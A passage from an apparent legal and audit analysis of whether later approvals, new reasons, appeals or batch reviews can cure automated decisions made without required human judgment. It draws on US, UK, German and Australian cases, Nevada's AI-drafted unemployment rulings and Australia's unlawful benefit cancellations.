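The facts were stronger in the D.C. Circuit's *Doolin Sec. Sav. Bank, F.S.B. v. Office of Thrift Supervision* (1998). An acting director had signed charges against a savings bank, which disputed his authority. After a long hearing, an administrative law judge proposed an order. A new director then reviewed the proposal and both sides' objections, and issued his own written opinion against the bank. The court held that he had made a "detached and considered judgment" that ratified the charges. Because he had considered the whole case before signing, the ruling offers little support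 for approvals given without that kind of review.

*Moose Jooce v. Food & Drug Administration* (D.C. Circuit, 2020) concerned a 2016 rule that brought e-cigarettes under tobacco law. A career official at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had issued the rule, and sellers argued that the Constitution reserved that power for properly appointed officers. In April 2019 the FDA's commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, ratified the rule, writing that he had reviewed it carefully and had been closely involved in the policy.

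The sellers replied that nearly three years of new evidence on the benefits of vaping had accumulated since 2016. The court held that Gottlieb didn't have to consider it, because the record for the rule had closed that year. Without evidence that the original defect was still causing harm, the court took his ratification at face value.

An official may not have to write even as much as Gottlieb did. In the seafood case, Judge Mehta gave the Commerce Department a chance to ratify a disputed import rule. He required a statement that acknowledged the dispute, confirmed that the official knew the rule's purpose and requirements, and ratified the rule. An official could honestly sign such a statement after reading a good summary.

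### A stricter test with the same result

The Third Circuit required more in *Advanced Disposal Services East, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (2016). Workers at a waste company had voted 60 to 58 to join a union. Dennis Walsh, the labour board's regional director, had supervised the vote, but the board had appointed him when it had too few valid members to act. The court held that anyone ratifying a decision must still have the authority to make it, have full knowledge of it, and make a detached and considered judgment of their own, so that nobody approves a decision blindly.

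Walsh had ratified "any and all actions" from the disputed period without mentioning the election or describing how he had reconsidered anything. The court called this a "barebones, blanket affirmation" but accepted it for three reasons. Walsh knew what he had done because he had supervised the election himself. He had later filed a complaint against the company that made sense only if the election was valid. Courts also presume that officials do their work properly, and the company's only evidence against Walsh was the ratification's lack of detail.

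The Third Circuit's test is therefore stricter than *Legi-Tech*'s mainly when a challenger has evidence of how the ratifier worked. The waste company had no such evidence, but the insurer's log records 2,000 approvals in 100 minutes.

Schiff (2021), in *Neither Safe, Nor Legal, Nor Rare*, argues that the D.C. Circuit should abandon this use of ratification, or at least require the ratifier to follow the substantive and significant procedural requirements for the original kind of act. Poon adds that ratification can leave the cause of the defect in place. The FEC had removed the two officers of Congress, but the FDA's career official could keep issuing rules after Gottlieb's ratification.

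Both critics are lawyers at the Pacific Legal Foundation, which represented the challengers in *Moose Jooce* and *Wille*, so they aren't neutral. Their concern about incentives is still reasonable, because an institution that can repair each defect with a short statement has little reason to prevent the next one. But Schiff's proposal could sometimes make an agency repeat years of public consultation because the wrong person signed the final page, which would be wasteful.

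### What the approving official did in *Wille v. Lutnick*

The rule in *Wille* prohibits people from coming within 50 yards of Hawaii's spinner dolphins. Those who sued included a dolphin guide and a psychotherapist who used dolphin encounters in her practice. Samuel Rauch, a deputy assistant administrator at the fisheries service, signed the rule for publication in 2021, and the challengers argued that someone in his position could not issue it.

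After the challengers sued, Richard Spinrad, the Senate-confirmed head of the service's parent agency, ratified the rule. The challengers agreed that he could have issued it himself. He stated in a signed declaration that he had "independently evaluated the Approach Rule and the basis for adopting it" and judged it still necessary. In October 2025, the Fourth Circuit held that his ratification cured any defect from the moment Rauch signed the rule, without deciding whether there had been a defect.

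Poon argued the appeal, and the challengers relied on the idea in his article that ratifying a rule changes the law retroactively, which an agency may do only if Congress has clearly allowed it. The judges disagreed because the rule had applied to everyone since its publication. In their view, Spinrad had confirmed an existing obligation rather than imposing a new one on past conduct.

The ruling has a limit that matters for automated decisions, because Spinrad could ratify only acts that he could have delegated to Rauch. The court held that these were ministerial acts, which require no independent discretion, such as signing a finished rule for publication. At least according to his declaration, Spinrad then exercised his own judgment about the rule. In the refusals example, the manager seems to have signed without exercising any judgment.

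### What carries over to the 2,000 refusals

Most of these cases concerned a rule or an enforcement action. The D.C. Circuit's *Rodriguez v. Blanks* (2021), a short unpublished judgment, is closer to the refusals because it concerned one man's request. Robert Rodriguez, a retired lieutenant colonel, wanted a retroactive promotion after an Army board found that he had suffered retaliation for whistleblowing. The board refused, and a Defense Department official whose authority he disputed upheld the refusal. A second official, who was Senate-confirmed, then reviewed her decision and ratified it. Ratification can therefore apply to a decision about an individual, but here several people had considered the request.

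The main premise of *Legi-Tech* does not hold for the insurer's 2,000 claims, because nobody had considered them. In *Legi-Tech*, the FEC's commissioners had already considered the case against the company, and the court doubted that making them reconsider it would improve anything. An officer who opened the disputed invoice now would be the first person to review it.

It is also quite conceivable that some results would change, since the auditor estimates that officers would have corrected about 48 of the refusals.

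The point about human nature still applies here. The manager knows that the letters went out weeks ago and that every reversal would need an explanation, and so might not be very open-minded even when reviewing the files slowly. But this is a reason to have someone else review the files, not to accept the manager's approvals.

Judges also avoid asking what an official was thinking. An auditor doesn't need to ask, because the log records the time of each approval and may show which files the manager opened. The presumption that officials do their work properly would not help a private insurer anyway.

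The conditions of ratification give a similarly mixed result:

| Condition | Spinrad and the dolphin rule | The manager and the refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Authority at both times | The challengers accepted that he had it | Met if the manager could refuse claims when the letters went out and still can |
| Knowledge of the facts | He stated that he knew the rule's contents, purpose and requirements | Not met, unless the manager studied the files earlier |
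| A considered judgment | He declared that he had made one | Doubtful, since the manager approved all 12 wrong refusals in the auditor's sample |
| An act that others may perform | Signing a finished rule | More plausible for a lapsed policy than for a disputed invoice |
| No unfairness to others | The public had been able to comment before the rule took effect | Some customers may have given up or missed a deadline |

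Ratification also requires that someone acted on the ratifier's behalf, a condition that is hard to apply to software because software isn't an agent in law. If the scoring sub-agent is only a tool, the insurer may already be responsible for the letters, and the manager's approval adds little.

Relating the approval back could also harm customers directly. Suppose the insurer gives customers 60 days to appeal, dates a refusal letter 3 May, and has a manager approve the refusal on 10 July. If the approval takes effect from 3 May, the customer's time to appeal ran out on 2 July, before any person had decided the claim. The insurer should at least restart the 60 days from the day it tells the customer about the approval.

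The manager is too late to do what the policy required, as the Solicitor General was after the filing deadline. The manager can at most adopt the refusals as the insurer's decisions.

Schiff's narrower proposal works better here than for rules. If ratifying a refusal required the same steps as making one, an officer would have to read the file. The insurer would need about 1,000 hours for the whole batch, but each customer would get a person's judgment.

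### Reasons written later

An institution may also try to repair a decision by giving better reasons for it later. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the US Supreme Court held that judges must assess a federal agency's decision on the grounds the agency relied on at the time. If those grounds are inadequate, a court can't uphold the decision on better grounds that the agency's lawyers offer afterward.

The Court applied this rule to an agency head in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). In 2017 the department's acting secretary, Elaine Duke, decided to end a programme that protected from deportation about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children. She relied on the Attorney General's view that the programme was unlawful. After a judge found her explanation inadequate, her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, left the decision in place and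 added her own policy reasons.

Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the department could either explain more fully the reasons it had in 2017 or make a new decision, for new reasons, and follow the procedures a new decision requires. Nielsen had kept Duke's decision, so her additional reasons didn't count.

Justice Kavanaugh thought the rule should stop lawyers from inventing reasons in court but should not exclude a department head's official explanation. That is a fair point when a senior official has thought about the policy. Roberts replied that people who challenge a decision shouldn't have to respond to reasons that keep changing. His reply seems even stronger for automated decisions, because a program can produce another plausible reason within seconds.

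Suppose a public agency uses the same arrangement of agents as the insurer. In May the scoring sub-agent refuses a claim because it misread the date on an invoice. In July the claimant complains, and a staff member asks a language model to explain the refusal. The model reads the file and writes that the invoice lacks the builder's registration number. This is true and might justify a refusal, but it played no part in the May refusal.

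Under the rule in *Regents*, the agency could elaborate only on the reason it had in May. For that it needs the data the sub-agent used, the score, and the version of the program that produced it. If the program always gives the same result for the same data, staff can reconstruct the calculation by running that version again. A language model's account of an old score is not a substitute, however convincing. If the agency kept only the word "refused", it has no original reason to explain and needs to decide the claim again.

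An auditor can use the distinction from *Chenery*, even though the case doesn't bind a private insurer. Each explanation should state when it was produced and whether it comes from the original calculation or a later reading of the file.

Ratification and a new decision also differ in which evidence must be considered. Gottlieb could ignore evidence from after 2016 because he was adopting the rule as it stood. If the manager did the same, the bank record the customer sent in June would make no difference. A manager who wants to rely on new reasons should have to consider the customer's new evidence too, and the refusal should then date from July.

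### What a late signature shows in an audit

The manager's signature on 10 July is evidence only of what the manager did that day, so it can't show that an officer reviewed the claim in May. Occasionally, though, a late entry records a review that took place on time. Suppose an officer read 30 of the 2,000 files before the letters went out, but the system failed to save her approvals. Her notes from that day and the log of documents she opened could prove that she read them. The auditor would then record 30 missing entries, which is less serious than 30 missing reviews.

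The PCAOB's standard AS 1215 requires anyone who adds a document to an auditor's file after its completion date to record the date, their name and the reason for adding it. Under the same standard, the auditors' spoken explanation alone isn't persuasive evidence that they did work the file doesn't show. The insurer could adopt both rules for late approvals. An approval entered in July with a May date would be worse than none, because it would hide the defect from the next auditor.

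A later review can still reduce the harm if it works. Auditors distinguish preventive controls, which stop an error from taking effect, from detective controls, which find it afterwards. An officer's approval before the letter goes out is preventive. If the insurer's officers had already been reading every unapproved refusal each week, they would have corrected the same 48 or so wrong refusals, up to about a week late. An auditor could count this weekly review as a compensating control that makes the approval failure less severe, but that failure would remain a finding.

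The credit a compensating control deserves depends on what it can catch. Suppose a clerk checks 30 random letters a day for an officer's approval. If 20% of letters lack approval, the clerk has a 1 − 0.8^30, or about 99.9%, chance of finding the fault on the first day. If an officer also read the files behind the unapproved letters in the sample, she would correct only about four of the 48 errors in a month, because the sample covers just 9% of the letters. The check would therefore be very likely to reveal a routing fault quickly, but it would protect few of the customers affected while the fault lasts.

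The manager's approvals did neither, since the insurer had already found the fault and the manager corrected none of the refusals.

### How long a repaired control must run

Once the insurer has repaired the routing, an auditor has to decide when to rely on the officers' approvals again. The PCAOB's AS 2201 requires a new control to have been in place long enough for the auditor to test how it is designed and whether it works in practice, but it doesn't set a number of days.

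The insurer has to show that no letter leaves without an approval and that officers really review what they approve. Showing that every letter has an approval takes less time. An auditor can try to send a test letter without one and see whether the system blocks it. If 59 letters chosen at random from those sent after the repair all have a timely approval, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the letters sent since then lack one. At about 330 refusals a day, the insurer would send 59 letters in a few hours.

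The number of letters isn't enough by itself, because the fault affected only certain claims and first appeared when someone tried to clear a backlog. The auditor should include those kinds of claims and repeat the test under a heavy load. A later software release could bring the fault back, so someone has to repeat the test after every change to the code that sends letters.

Testing the officers with planted errors takes weeks, and the period should include some busy days, when officers have less time for each file.

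In a financial audit under AS 2201, the auditor assesses whether controls are effective on a particular date, usually the end of the company's financial year. A company can therefore repair a control in October, let the auditor test it until December and receive a favourable opinion for that year-end. The opinion would not mean that the control had worked in May. If the insurer passes such a test, customers who are refused next year can expect an officer to have read their claims first, but the claims of the 2,000 people with the old letters will still be unread.

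## A fresh decision on review or appeal

An officer could still open the 2,000 unread claims and decide each one afresh. She would start from the documents and the insurance terms, take any new evidence, hear the customer's account and could reach any result the terms allow. In an approval, she would start from the refusal and decide only whether to keep it.

For the disputed invoice, even a careful approval would be based only on what was already in the file, but an officer making a fresh decision could ask the customer for her bank record and pay the claim.

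A fresh decision is the remedy most likely to work because it can repair several defects at once. The officer has authority to refuse the claim even if the scoring sub-agent did not. She weighs the evidence in July even if nobody did in May, and she can notice that a sub-agent misread a date when she reads the invoice herself. Unlike ratification, a fresh decision does not need an earlier act to adopt, so it can stand even if the earlier refusal had no legal effect.

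### An unfair hearing followed by a fair appeal

Courts have disagreed about whether a good second decision makes up for a bad first one. In *Leary v National Union of Vehicle Builders* (1971), a case about a trade union's decision on a man's membership, the judge, Robert Megarry, held that as a general rule a fair appeal cannot cure an unfair first hearing. A member with a right to both a fair hearing and an appeal loses one of them if the appeal is the first fair hearing he gets.

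The insurer's customers could make the same complaint. The policy gave them an officer's review and, if they objected, an appeal. A customer whose claim nobody reads until the appeal gets one human decision instead of two. The second decision can matter a great deal. Nick van Terheyden had to go to a third decision-maker before Cigna paid for his blood test.

In *Calvin v Carr* (1979), the stewards of the Australian Jockey Club in New South Wales had disqualified a racehorse's part-owner, who appealed to the club's committee and lost. He then argued that the stewards had treated him unfairly and that the appeal could not repair this. The Privy Council, a London court that still heard some Australian appeals, refused to lay down an absolute rule. Sometimes the rules provide for a complete rehearing that replaces the first hearing, and sometimes a person is entitled to fairness at both stages.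 In cases between these two, a court asks whether there has been "a fair result reached by fair methods".

The judges also described when an appeal would not be good enough. The original defect may be too flagrant or its consequences too severe. The appeal may repeat the defect, or the appeal body may have prejudged the case or have only a transcript of the first hearing to work from. An insurer's appeals team could fail in the same ways. If it relies on the scoring sub-agent's score, it repeats the defect, and if it sees only the extraction sub-agent's summary, it cannot make a full enquiry.

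Lord Wilberforce reasoned that people who join an organisation or enter a contract should be taken to have agreed to accept a decision that is fair in the end. This reasoning fits an insurance customer better than someone whose benefit a public agency has stopped, because the claimant made no such agreement.

British employment cases have taken the idea further. In *Sartor v P and O European Ferries (Felixstowe) Ltd* (1992), Lord Justice Ralph Gibson said an appeal by rehearing had cured any earlier defects. In *Taylor v OCS Group Ltd* (2006), a profoundly deaf IT worker had an interpreter for only part of his disciplinary hearing. According to the judgment published by The National Archives, an employment tribunal found that hearing "fundamentally and hopelessly flawed" and held that the employer's internal appeal had not fixed it. The Court of Appeal said it does not matter whether an appeal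 is a rehearing or a review, as long as the disciplinary process as a whole was fair. In *Khan v Stripestar Ltd* (2016), an appeal tribunal set no limit on the first-stage defects that a thorough and effective appeal can cure.

*Khan* is the insurer's best authority, since having no person involved at the first stage is arguably just a very serious defect in that stage. But the test in unfair dismissal law is whether the employer behaved reasonably overall, so *Khan* doesn't establish that a public agency may skip a review that a statute requires and leave the matter to appeals.

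The insurer can avoid choosing between *Leary* and *Calvin* by having an officer make the fresh decision as a new first decision and a different person hear any appeal against it. Each customer then gets both stages, although late.

### Appealing a decision that may have no legal effect

When nobody with authority has refused a claim, the applicant may first have to show that there is a decision to appeal. Conticelli's *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals* (2026) describes a Dutch case in which an online form told someone that they did not qualify for COVID support. When the applicant objected, the authority would not treat the message as a decision. The District Court of Amsterdam treated it as one, which opened the way to both an administrative review and an appeal.

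Australia's Federal Court had dealt with a similar argument in *Collector of Customs (NSW) v Brian Lawlor Automotive* (1979), a case about the revocation of a company's warehouse licence. It held that the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (replaced by a new body in 2024) could review a decision an official had in fact made, even if that decision had no legal effect, and then decide the matter on its merits. *Calvin v Carr* takes the same practical approach, accepting that an unfair decision may be invalid but calling it "wholly unreal" to treat the decision as non-existent when someone wants to appeal.

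This means that the agency's lack of authority should not prevent a person refused by a program from appealing. *Pintarich* makes this less certain, because if a decision requires a person to reach a conclusion, an agency might argue that a program's letter isn't a decision even in fact. A deeming provision answers that argument. Without one, the recipient can reply that the agency sent the letter as a decision and acted on it. That fits the reasoning in *Brian Lawlor* better than letting the agency deny that its refusal was a decision.

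### Late hearings in Germany and a new judge in the United States

Section 45 of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act lists defects that an authority can correct later. The authority can supply missing reasons, hear the person, accept a late application, or obtain a required committee decision or the required participation of another authority. It can do so until the end of the last court stage that examines the facts. The defect then no longer counts, unless it was so serious that the decision was void from the start. Section 46 covers defects that obviously did not affect the decision.

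The Federal Administrative Court has held that a late hearing repairs the omission only if the authority properly considers what the person says. Sending a form letter that invites comments would therefore not be enough if nobody reads them.

The list in section 45 does not include an official's own examination of the evidence. If a program refused a storm repair grant without giving reasons, the agency could use the section to add reasons, but not to make up for the fact that no official had exercised judgment. Conticelli reports that a German court would treat the lack of human intervention as unlawful in itself if the decision involved some discretion. The agency would be safer making a new decision, or having the authority that hears objections reconsider the merits.

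In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the US Supreme Court required a different judge to make the fresh decision. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission had selected an in-house judge, Cameron Elliot, who heard a case against the investment adviser Raymond Lucia and ruled against him. The Court held that the Constitution required someone with higher authority to appoint such judges, and gave Lucia a new hearing. Elliot could not conduct it, even if he had since been properly appointed, because he had already decided the case and could not be expected to consider it as though he hadn't.

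Nobody had shown that Elliot was biased. Justice Breyer disagreed with this part of the ruling because he saw no reason to exclude a judge whose only defect was how he was appointed. Yan's experiment with trainee teachers somewhat supports the majority's caution. Assigning a different judge also takes little effort compared with holding a new hearing.

*Lucia* concerned an appointment, so it doesn't settle what to do about software. Its reasoning suggests that the manager who approved the 2,000 refusals shouldn't decide them afresh. Neither a second run of the scoring sub-agent nor another copy of the same model would count as a different decision-maker.

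An official who makes a fresh decision still has to look at the case itself. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (Pasquale, 2025) discusses the Australian case *Tickner v Chapman*, in which a minister had to consider people's representations about a sacred site before deciding whether to protect it. The minister relied on a summary, and the judges held that he had to know what the representations said and form his own view of them. Pasquale accepts that a minister need not read every page of a 700-page file, as long as he considers the core arguments. The official could use an AI summary to navigate a claim, but she should read the disputed invoice and the customer's letter herself.

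### Harm that a later decision cannot repair

Some of the harm happens before any appeal begins. In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), a school board dismissed a security guard, James Loudermill, for not disclosing a felony conviction on his job application. He said he had believed it was a misdemeanour, a less serious offence. His appeal took about nine months. The US Supreme Court held that the board should have told him the charge and the evidence and let him respond before it dismissed him. The chance to respond could have been brief, because a full hearing was to follow.

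The constitutional rule protects people from losing a public job or benefit that they are entitled to keep, so it wouldn't help the insurer's customers. It also has limits for public bodies. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the same court weighed the person's interest, the risk of a mistake and the government's interest in efficiency, and let the government stop disability benefits before an oral hearing. If a program makes many mistakes, that would strengthen the argument for a human check before the benefit stops. If a tenant loses her flat because her benefit stopped in May, a fresh decision in July can give her the missing money, but it can't get the flat back.

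Evidence also disappears over time. A customer who claims for a soaked carpet may throw it away in June, leaving an officer in July with only two photographs. In a dismissal case before the Supreme Court of Jamaica, one party argued against a completely new hearing because nine years had passed and witnesses' memories had faded. In the refusals example, the insurer caused the delay, so it would be fair for its officers to give customers the benefit of the doubt when evidence has been lost since the letter.

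An appeal also shifts work to the person affected. Under the insurer's policy, customers did not have to do anything to get an officer's review. To appeal, they have to suspect a mistake, find the deadline, collect documents and write a letter. German law reduces this burden a little. If someone missed the deadline for a challenge because the authority gave no reasons or no hearing, section 45 treats the delay as not their fault. The insurer could remove most of the burden by deciding all 2,000 claims again without waiting for complaints, as some public programmes have done with whole batches.

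Even when people appeal, the reviewer may make the same mistake as the program. Allars (2024), in *Automated Decision-Making and Review of Administrative Decisions*, concludes that internal reviews, tribunals and courts in Australia may not correct automated decisions satisfactorily. She stresses that the Robodebt scheme, which raised debts against welfare recipients, caused harm because officials had built an unlawful policy into the system. An officer applying that policy by hand would have reached the same wrong result.

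### Example: 80% of appeals succeed and 90% of errors remain

Suppose, as the auditor estimated, that 80 of the 2,000 refusals were wrong. Ten customers appeal. Eight are among the 80 who should have been paid, and two are among the 1,920 who were correctly refused. The appeals team decides all ten correctly.

| | Wrong refusals | Correct refusals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 80 | 1,920 | 2,000 |
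| Appeals | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Successful appeals | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Errors still in place | 72 | – | 72 |

The insurer can truthfully report that 80% of appeals succeed. It has still left 90% of its errors in place. The share of errors that appeals correct depends on two other quantities:

*share of errors corrected = a × s*

Here *a* is the share of wrongly refused people who appeal, and *s* is the share of those people who win. In the example, *a* is 10% and *s* is 100%, so appeals correct 10% of the errors. The formula doesn't include the success rate, which is the share of all appeals that succeed. If a longer appeal form halved the number of appeals from each group, the success rate would stay at 80%, but only four people would get their money.

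A 2018 report by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services found a similar combination in Medicare Advantage. From 2014 to 2016, insurers reversed 75% of the denials that patients and healthcare providers appealed, but only 1% of denials reached a first appeal, so appeals reversed about 0.75% of all denials. The figures include refusals to pay for treatment that patients had already received, so they are not directly comparable with KFF's later figures for prior authorizations.

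### When a program helps decide the appeal

There is less reason to think an appeal repairs an automated decision if another program decides the appeal. France's data protection act of 1978, as amended in 2018, lets public bodies make some individual decisions by algorithm alone, subject to conditions, but it does not let them decide an administrative appeal solely by automated processing of personal data. An agency can therefore refuse a grant automatically, but a person has to take part when the applicant asks it to reconsider.

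The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar rule for online platforms, except those run by the smallest companies. Users have at least six months to complain about decisions such as the removal of a post or the suspension of an account. Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide these complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means.

Both rules concentrate human attention on disputed cases, which is a sensible use of limited staff if the first decisions are simple. But they don't guarantee a fresh decision. A platform could have a program draft the answer to every complaint and employ one qualified person to supervise thousands of drafts. Whether her involvement makes the decisions "not solely" automated depends on whether she examines the complaints. Prior review has the same problem, but approving a draft without examining the complaint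 is worse on appeal, because there may be nobody left to notice the error.

### Nevada's AI-drafted rulings

Nevada plans a system in which a person holds the hearing and generative AI drafts the ruling. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*, the state's employment department had more than 10,000 unemployment appeals outstanding in 2024. It approved a contract with Google that August.

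A state-employed referee first hears evidence from both sides. The tool then goes through the hearing transcript and documents. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* explains that the tool also retrieves material from a database of Nevada unemployment law and earlier appeals. It drafts a ruling, which the referee can sign or revise.

In March 2026, The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported that the department expected to start using the tool in the coming weeks, after low accuracy had delayed it. In tests on old appeals, the tool had sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or missed documents, but the department's director, Christopher Sewell, said staff had fixed these faults. *Wrong answers, faster*, a later opinion column in the same publication, says that the department has rolled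 out the tool, but gives no launch date or number of rulings. Referees therefore probably now sign rulings drafted by AI, though this is not well documented.

The department's own account is harder to reconcile with these reports. *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an award entry by the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation, claimed that the tool had cut decision times by up to 75% and improved consistency. But the department was still preparing to use the tool in March 2026, so those claims cannot be taken as results from routine use.

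The contract requires state workers to judge the tool's decision correct in nine cases out of ten. At exactly that rate, 10,000 appeals would produce 1,000 wrong drafts. If referees caught 60% of them, the same rate as the officers in the refusals example, 400 wrong rulings would go out. Referees also make mistakes without the tool, so the state would need to know how often they do to tell whether the tool makes rulings better or worse.

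A department spokesperson said that the tool takes five minutes and that human review can add 10 to 30 more. Writing a ruling without AI takes from 10 minutes to several hours. The tool may therefore make the simplest cases slower. It saves the most time in complex cases, where checking the draft against the evidence is hardest.

The procedure may also make it easier to agree than to disagree. According to the reporter Todd Feathers, quoted by Pasquale, a referee who disagrees with the recommendation revises it, and the department investigates the discrepancy. Investigating is a good way to find faults in the tool. But a referee with a long queue can avoid the extra work by signing, and the department would learn nothing from the wrong drafts she accepts.

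A referee's mistakes may be hard to correct later. Elizabeth Carmona, a lawyer at Nevada Legal Services, explained in Engadget's *Nevada will use Google AI to process a backlog of unemployment cases* that a district court cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's on questions of fact. If the AI tool wrongly writes that a worker resigned and the referee signs the decision, a court might have to accept that finding.

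The referee has an advantage over the manager in the refusals example because she has heard the witnesses. If she records the result and her main findings after the hearing but before she opens the draft, she can make a fresh decision and use the tool to write it up. If she opens the draft first, it may anchor her view of what she heard. An auditor could check whether she wrote her notes before opening the draft and whether the ruling follows from them.

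## What happened when whole batches of decisions were reviewed again

An institution can review a whole batch of decisions again without waiting for people to appeal. Authorities in Australia and the United States have tried this after staff skipped a judgment that the law required or signed papers they hadn't read. The tests their reviewers chose to identify who had been harmed left out some of the people affected.

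### Australia's cancelled benefits

Australians on unemployment payments have to meet conditions such as attending appointments and applying for jobs. Since 2018 the government has enforced these conditions through the Targeted Compliance Framework, a largely automated system of demerits and penalties. Private employment companies record most of the demerits. When someone collects five in six months, Services Australia, the benefits agency, decides whether they can meet the conditions. If it decides they can, they enter a penalty stage, where the third failure leads to cancellation of their payments. They then lose four weeks' money and have to apply again.

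Until April 2022, the law said that the head of the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) "must" impose the penalty on anyone who had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may". According to *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, an official now had to consider whether cancelling the payment was an appropriate response to the person's circumstances, even if the person had no excuse. For example, someone might miss a morning appointment but turn up later the same day.

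Nobody changed the computer system. An official at Services Australia still decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse, but if the official recorded a failure, the system cancelled the payment immediately. Between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024, it cancelled payments 985 times, affecting 964 people.

A person took part in each case but answered only the first of two questions. Section 6A, the deeming provision, could treat each cancellation as a decision by the head of the department, but nobody had exercised the discretion. The Ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful.

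### Why quality assurance missed the error

DEWR had asked for the amendment because it believed this would bring the law into line with existing practice. Its policy staff thought the department's lawyers knew how the automated process worked, and the lawyers thought the policy staff understood the new wording. Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" in April 2021 and called it "critically important" to meet. After a meeting four days later, DEWR wrote that it understood the change would not affect Services Australia.

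Both agencies had quality checks. DEWR's reviews focused on the content of decisions, and its software tests compared the system with its business rules, which nobody had updated. Services Australia looked for decisions that the legislation didn't support, but assumed that the automatic cancellations were lawful. Auditors have to take their criteria from the current law, because a test against the old rules could have passed all 985 cancellations.

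DEWR also had reason to distrust the system. In April 2020 its IT staff found a fault that kept people in the penalty stage too long, and in 2021 they found another. DEWR fixed both in 2023, but the fixes caused a third fault, which affected 73 people. In June 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte finished a review of the system and could give no assurance about the integrity of the system's decisions.

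Outside lawyers noticed the missing discretion in September 2023 while advising DEWR on another matter. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice, received a draft in March 2024 and stopped the cancellations in July, almost ten months after the first warning. The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped them in September, but thought DEWR knew enough to do so by March. DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for persistent mutual obligation failures* omits this period and gives July 2024 as the date the problem became clear.

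### Who would probably have kept their payment

DEWR began contacting the 964 people in June 2025. It used a government scheme that compensates people for defective administration, because limits on back payments left no practical remedy under social security law. Under the scheme, officials must decide in each case whether there was a defect, whether it directly caused a loss and how much to pay.

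According to DEWR's *Standard Operating Procedures*, the reviewing officers could assume that every case had the defect. They had to decide whether it was "probable" that an official who used the discretion properly would not have cancelled the payment. They considered factors such as illness, violence, unstable housing and poor literacy, and whether the person could realistically have met the conditions. Information that came to light later also counted if it concerned the person's situation up to the cancellation.

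An officer first examined the existing records. If these didn't support compensation, a second officer checked the case, and DEWR then invited the person to send more information. DEWR called the second officer's check a look "with fresh eyes", but that officer could see the first one's recommendation, so the check wasn't blind.

DEWR did not word the test consistently. Elsewhere in the procedures, the test is whether a different decision "may" have been taken. The department told the public that it repaid people if the original decision had overlooked relevant information in the records. "Probable" is harder to satisfy than the realistic possibility that was enough in *LPDT*. Some difference from the court's test is defensible, because a court that finds a material defect usually orders a new decision, while DEWR was deciding whether to pay for a loss. But these people did not get a new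 decision in which an official could use the discretion.

The department's figures for 1 December 2025 appear in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025):

| Result of DEWR's review | People |
|---|---|
| Compensation recommended on first review of the records | 603 |
| Recommended after a second look at the records | 11 |
| Recommended after the person sent more information | 37 |
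| Not recommended | 313 |
| Total | 964 |

DEWR later found that one of the 603 was ineligible because they had received another benefit for the same period. The 651 recommendations came to about 936,000 Australian dollars, or $1,440 each. By then 604 people had received their money.

For 651 of the 964, about two-thirds, DEWR was persuaded that an official would probably have decided differently. That is not the share of cancellations that were wrong, since all 985 had the process defect. DEWR also told its officers that reasonable people can disagree about a discretionary decision, so some of the 651 might have lost their payment if another official had considered the case.

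Missing information could also make the figure too low, since people received no compensation if neither the records nor their own evidence showed a probable loss. DEWR asked 361 people for more information, and only 54 replied. It recommended compensation for 37 of the 54, or 69%. If the others had replied and succeeded at the same rate, about 200 more people would have qualified, and the overall share would have been close to 90%. The real share is probably lower than that, because people with good evidence are more likely to reply.

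### The dispute over compensation

The Ombudsman found that DEWR's approach was "not fair or reasonable". DEWR had made the error, but job seekers had to produce evidence about events up to three years earlier. DEWR's first letter didn't tell them when or why it had cancelled their payment. Many were also badly placed to answer. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with an average of 16% of people using the employment service. Of those affected, 24% had a recorded vulnerability such as homelessness, mental illness or poor literacy.

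The Ombudsman also objected that people had to make a separate claim for further losses, such as the cost of borrowing money while they had no income. By December 2025 nobody had made one. He wanted DEWR to ask about all losses, including stress and trauma, before deciding how much to pay.

DEWR replied that the scheme requires it to consider each person individually and establish an actual loss. This has some logic, because if an official who considered everything would still have cancelled the payment, compensation puts the person in a better position than a lawful decision would have. But DEWR could not know what most officials would have decided, and its own error caused that uncertainty. Paying the other 313 people the average amount would have cost about $450,000, in a programme that cost about $1.26 billion in 2024–25. Those payments might have needed another legal basis, because this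 scheme pays only for losses that the defect caused.

The government has since announced compensation for other cancellations. DEWR's *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework* covers people who lost payments for refusing or losing a job, where officials may not have used their discretion properly. It also covers people whose payments the system generally cancelled too early when they failed to get back in touch. These groups are much larger than the first group. ACOSS, a welfare campaign group, said in March 2025 that newly disclosed failures affected over 10,000 people.

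DEWR planned to start sending invitations to claim in October 2026. A written statement is usually enough evidence for the lost benefit itself, and people can claim for further losses on the same form. This deals with much of the Ombudsman's criticism, but everyone now has to apply, whereas in the first programme DEWR recommended payment for 603 people without asking them for anything. DEWR's list of eligible decisions does not mention the original 985 cancellations, so the 313 people still without compensation would have to ask for another review or make a separate claim.

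DEWR resumed two of the penalties on 26 October 2026. The Australian Greens' *Employment services "punishment without trial" is back* (2026) had objected to the plan in August. The cancellations for repeated failures remain paused. Duggan, who heads DEWR, expects them to resume in early 2027, according to *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*. Duggan also says the government has committed to human involvement in key parts of the process, with discretion where the law requires it. The discretion matters more than the human involvement, because an official was already involved in the 985 cancellations.

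### Michigan's findings of fraud

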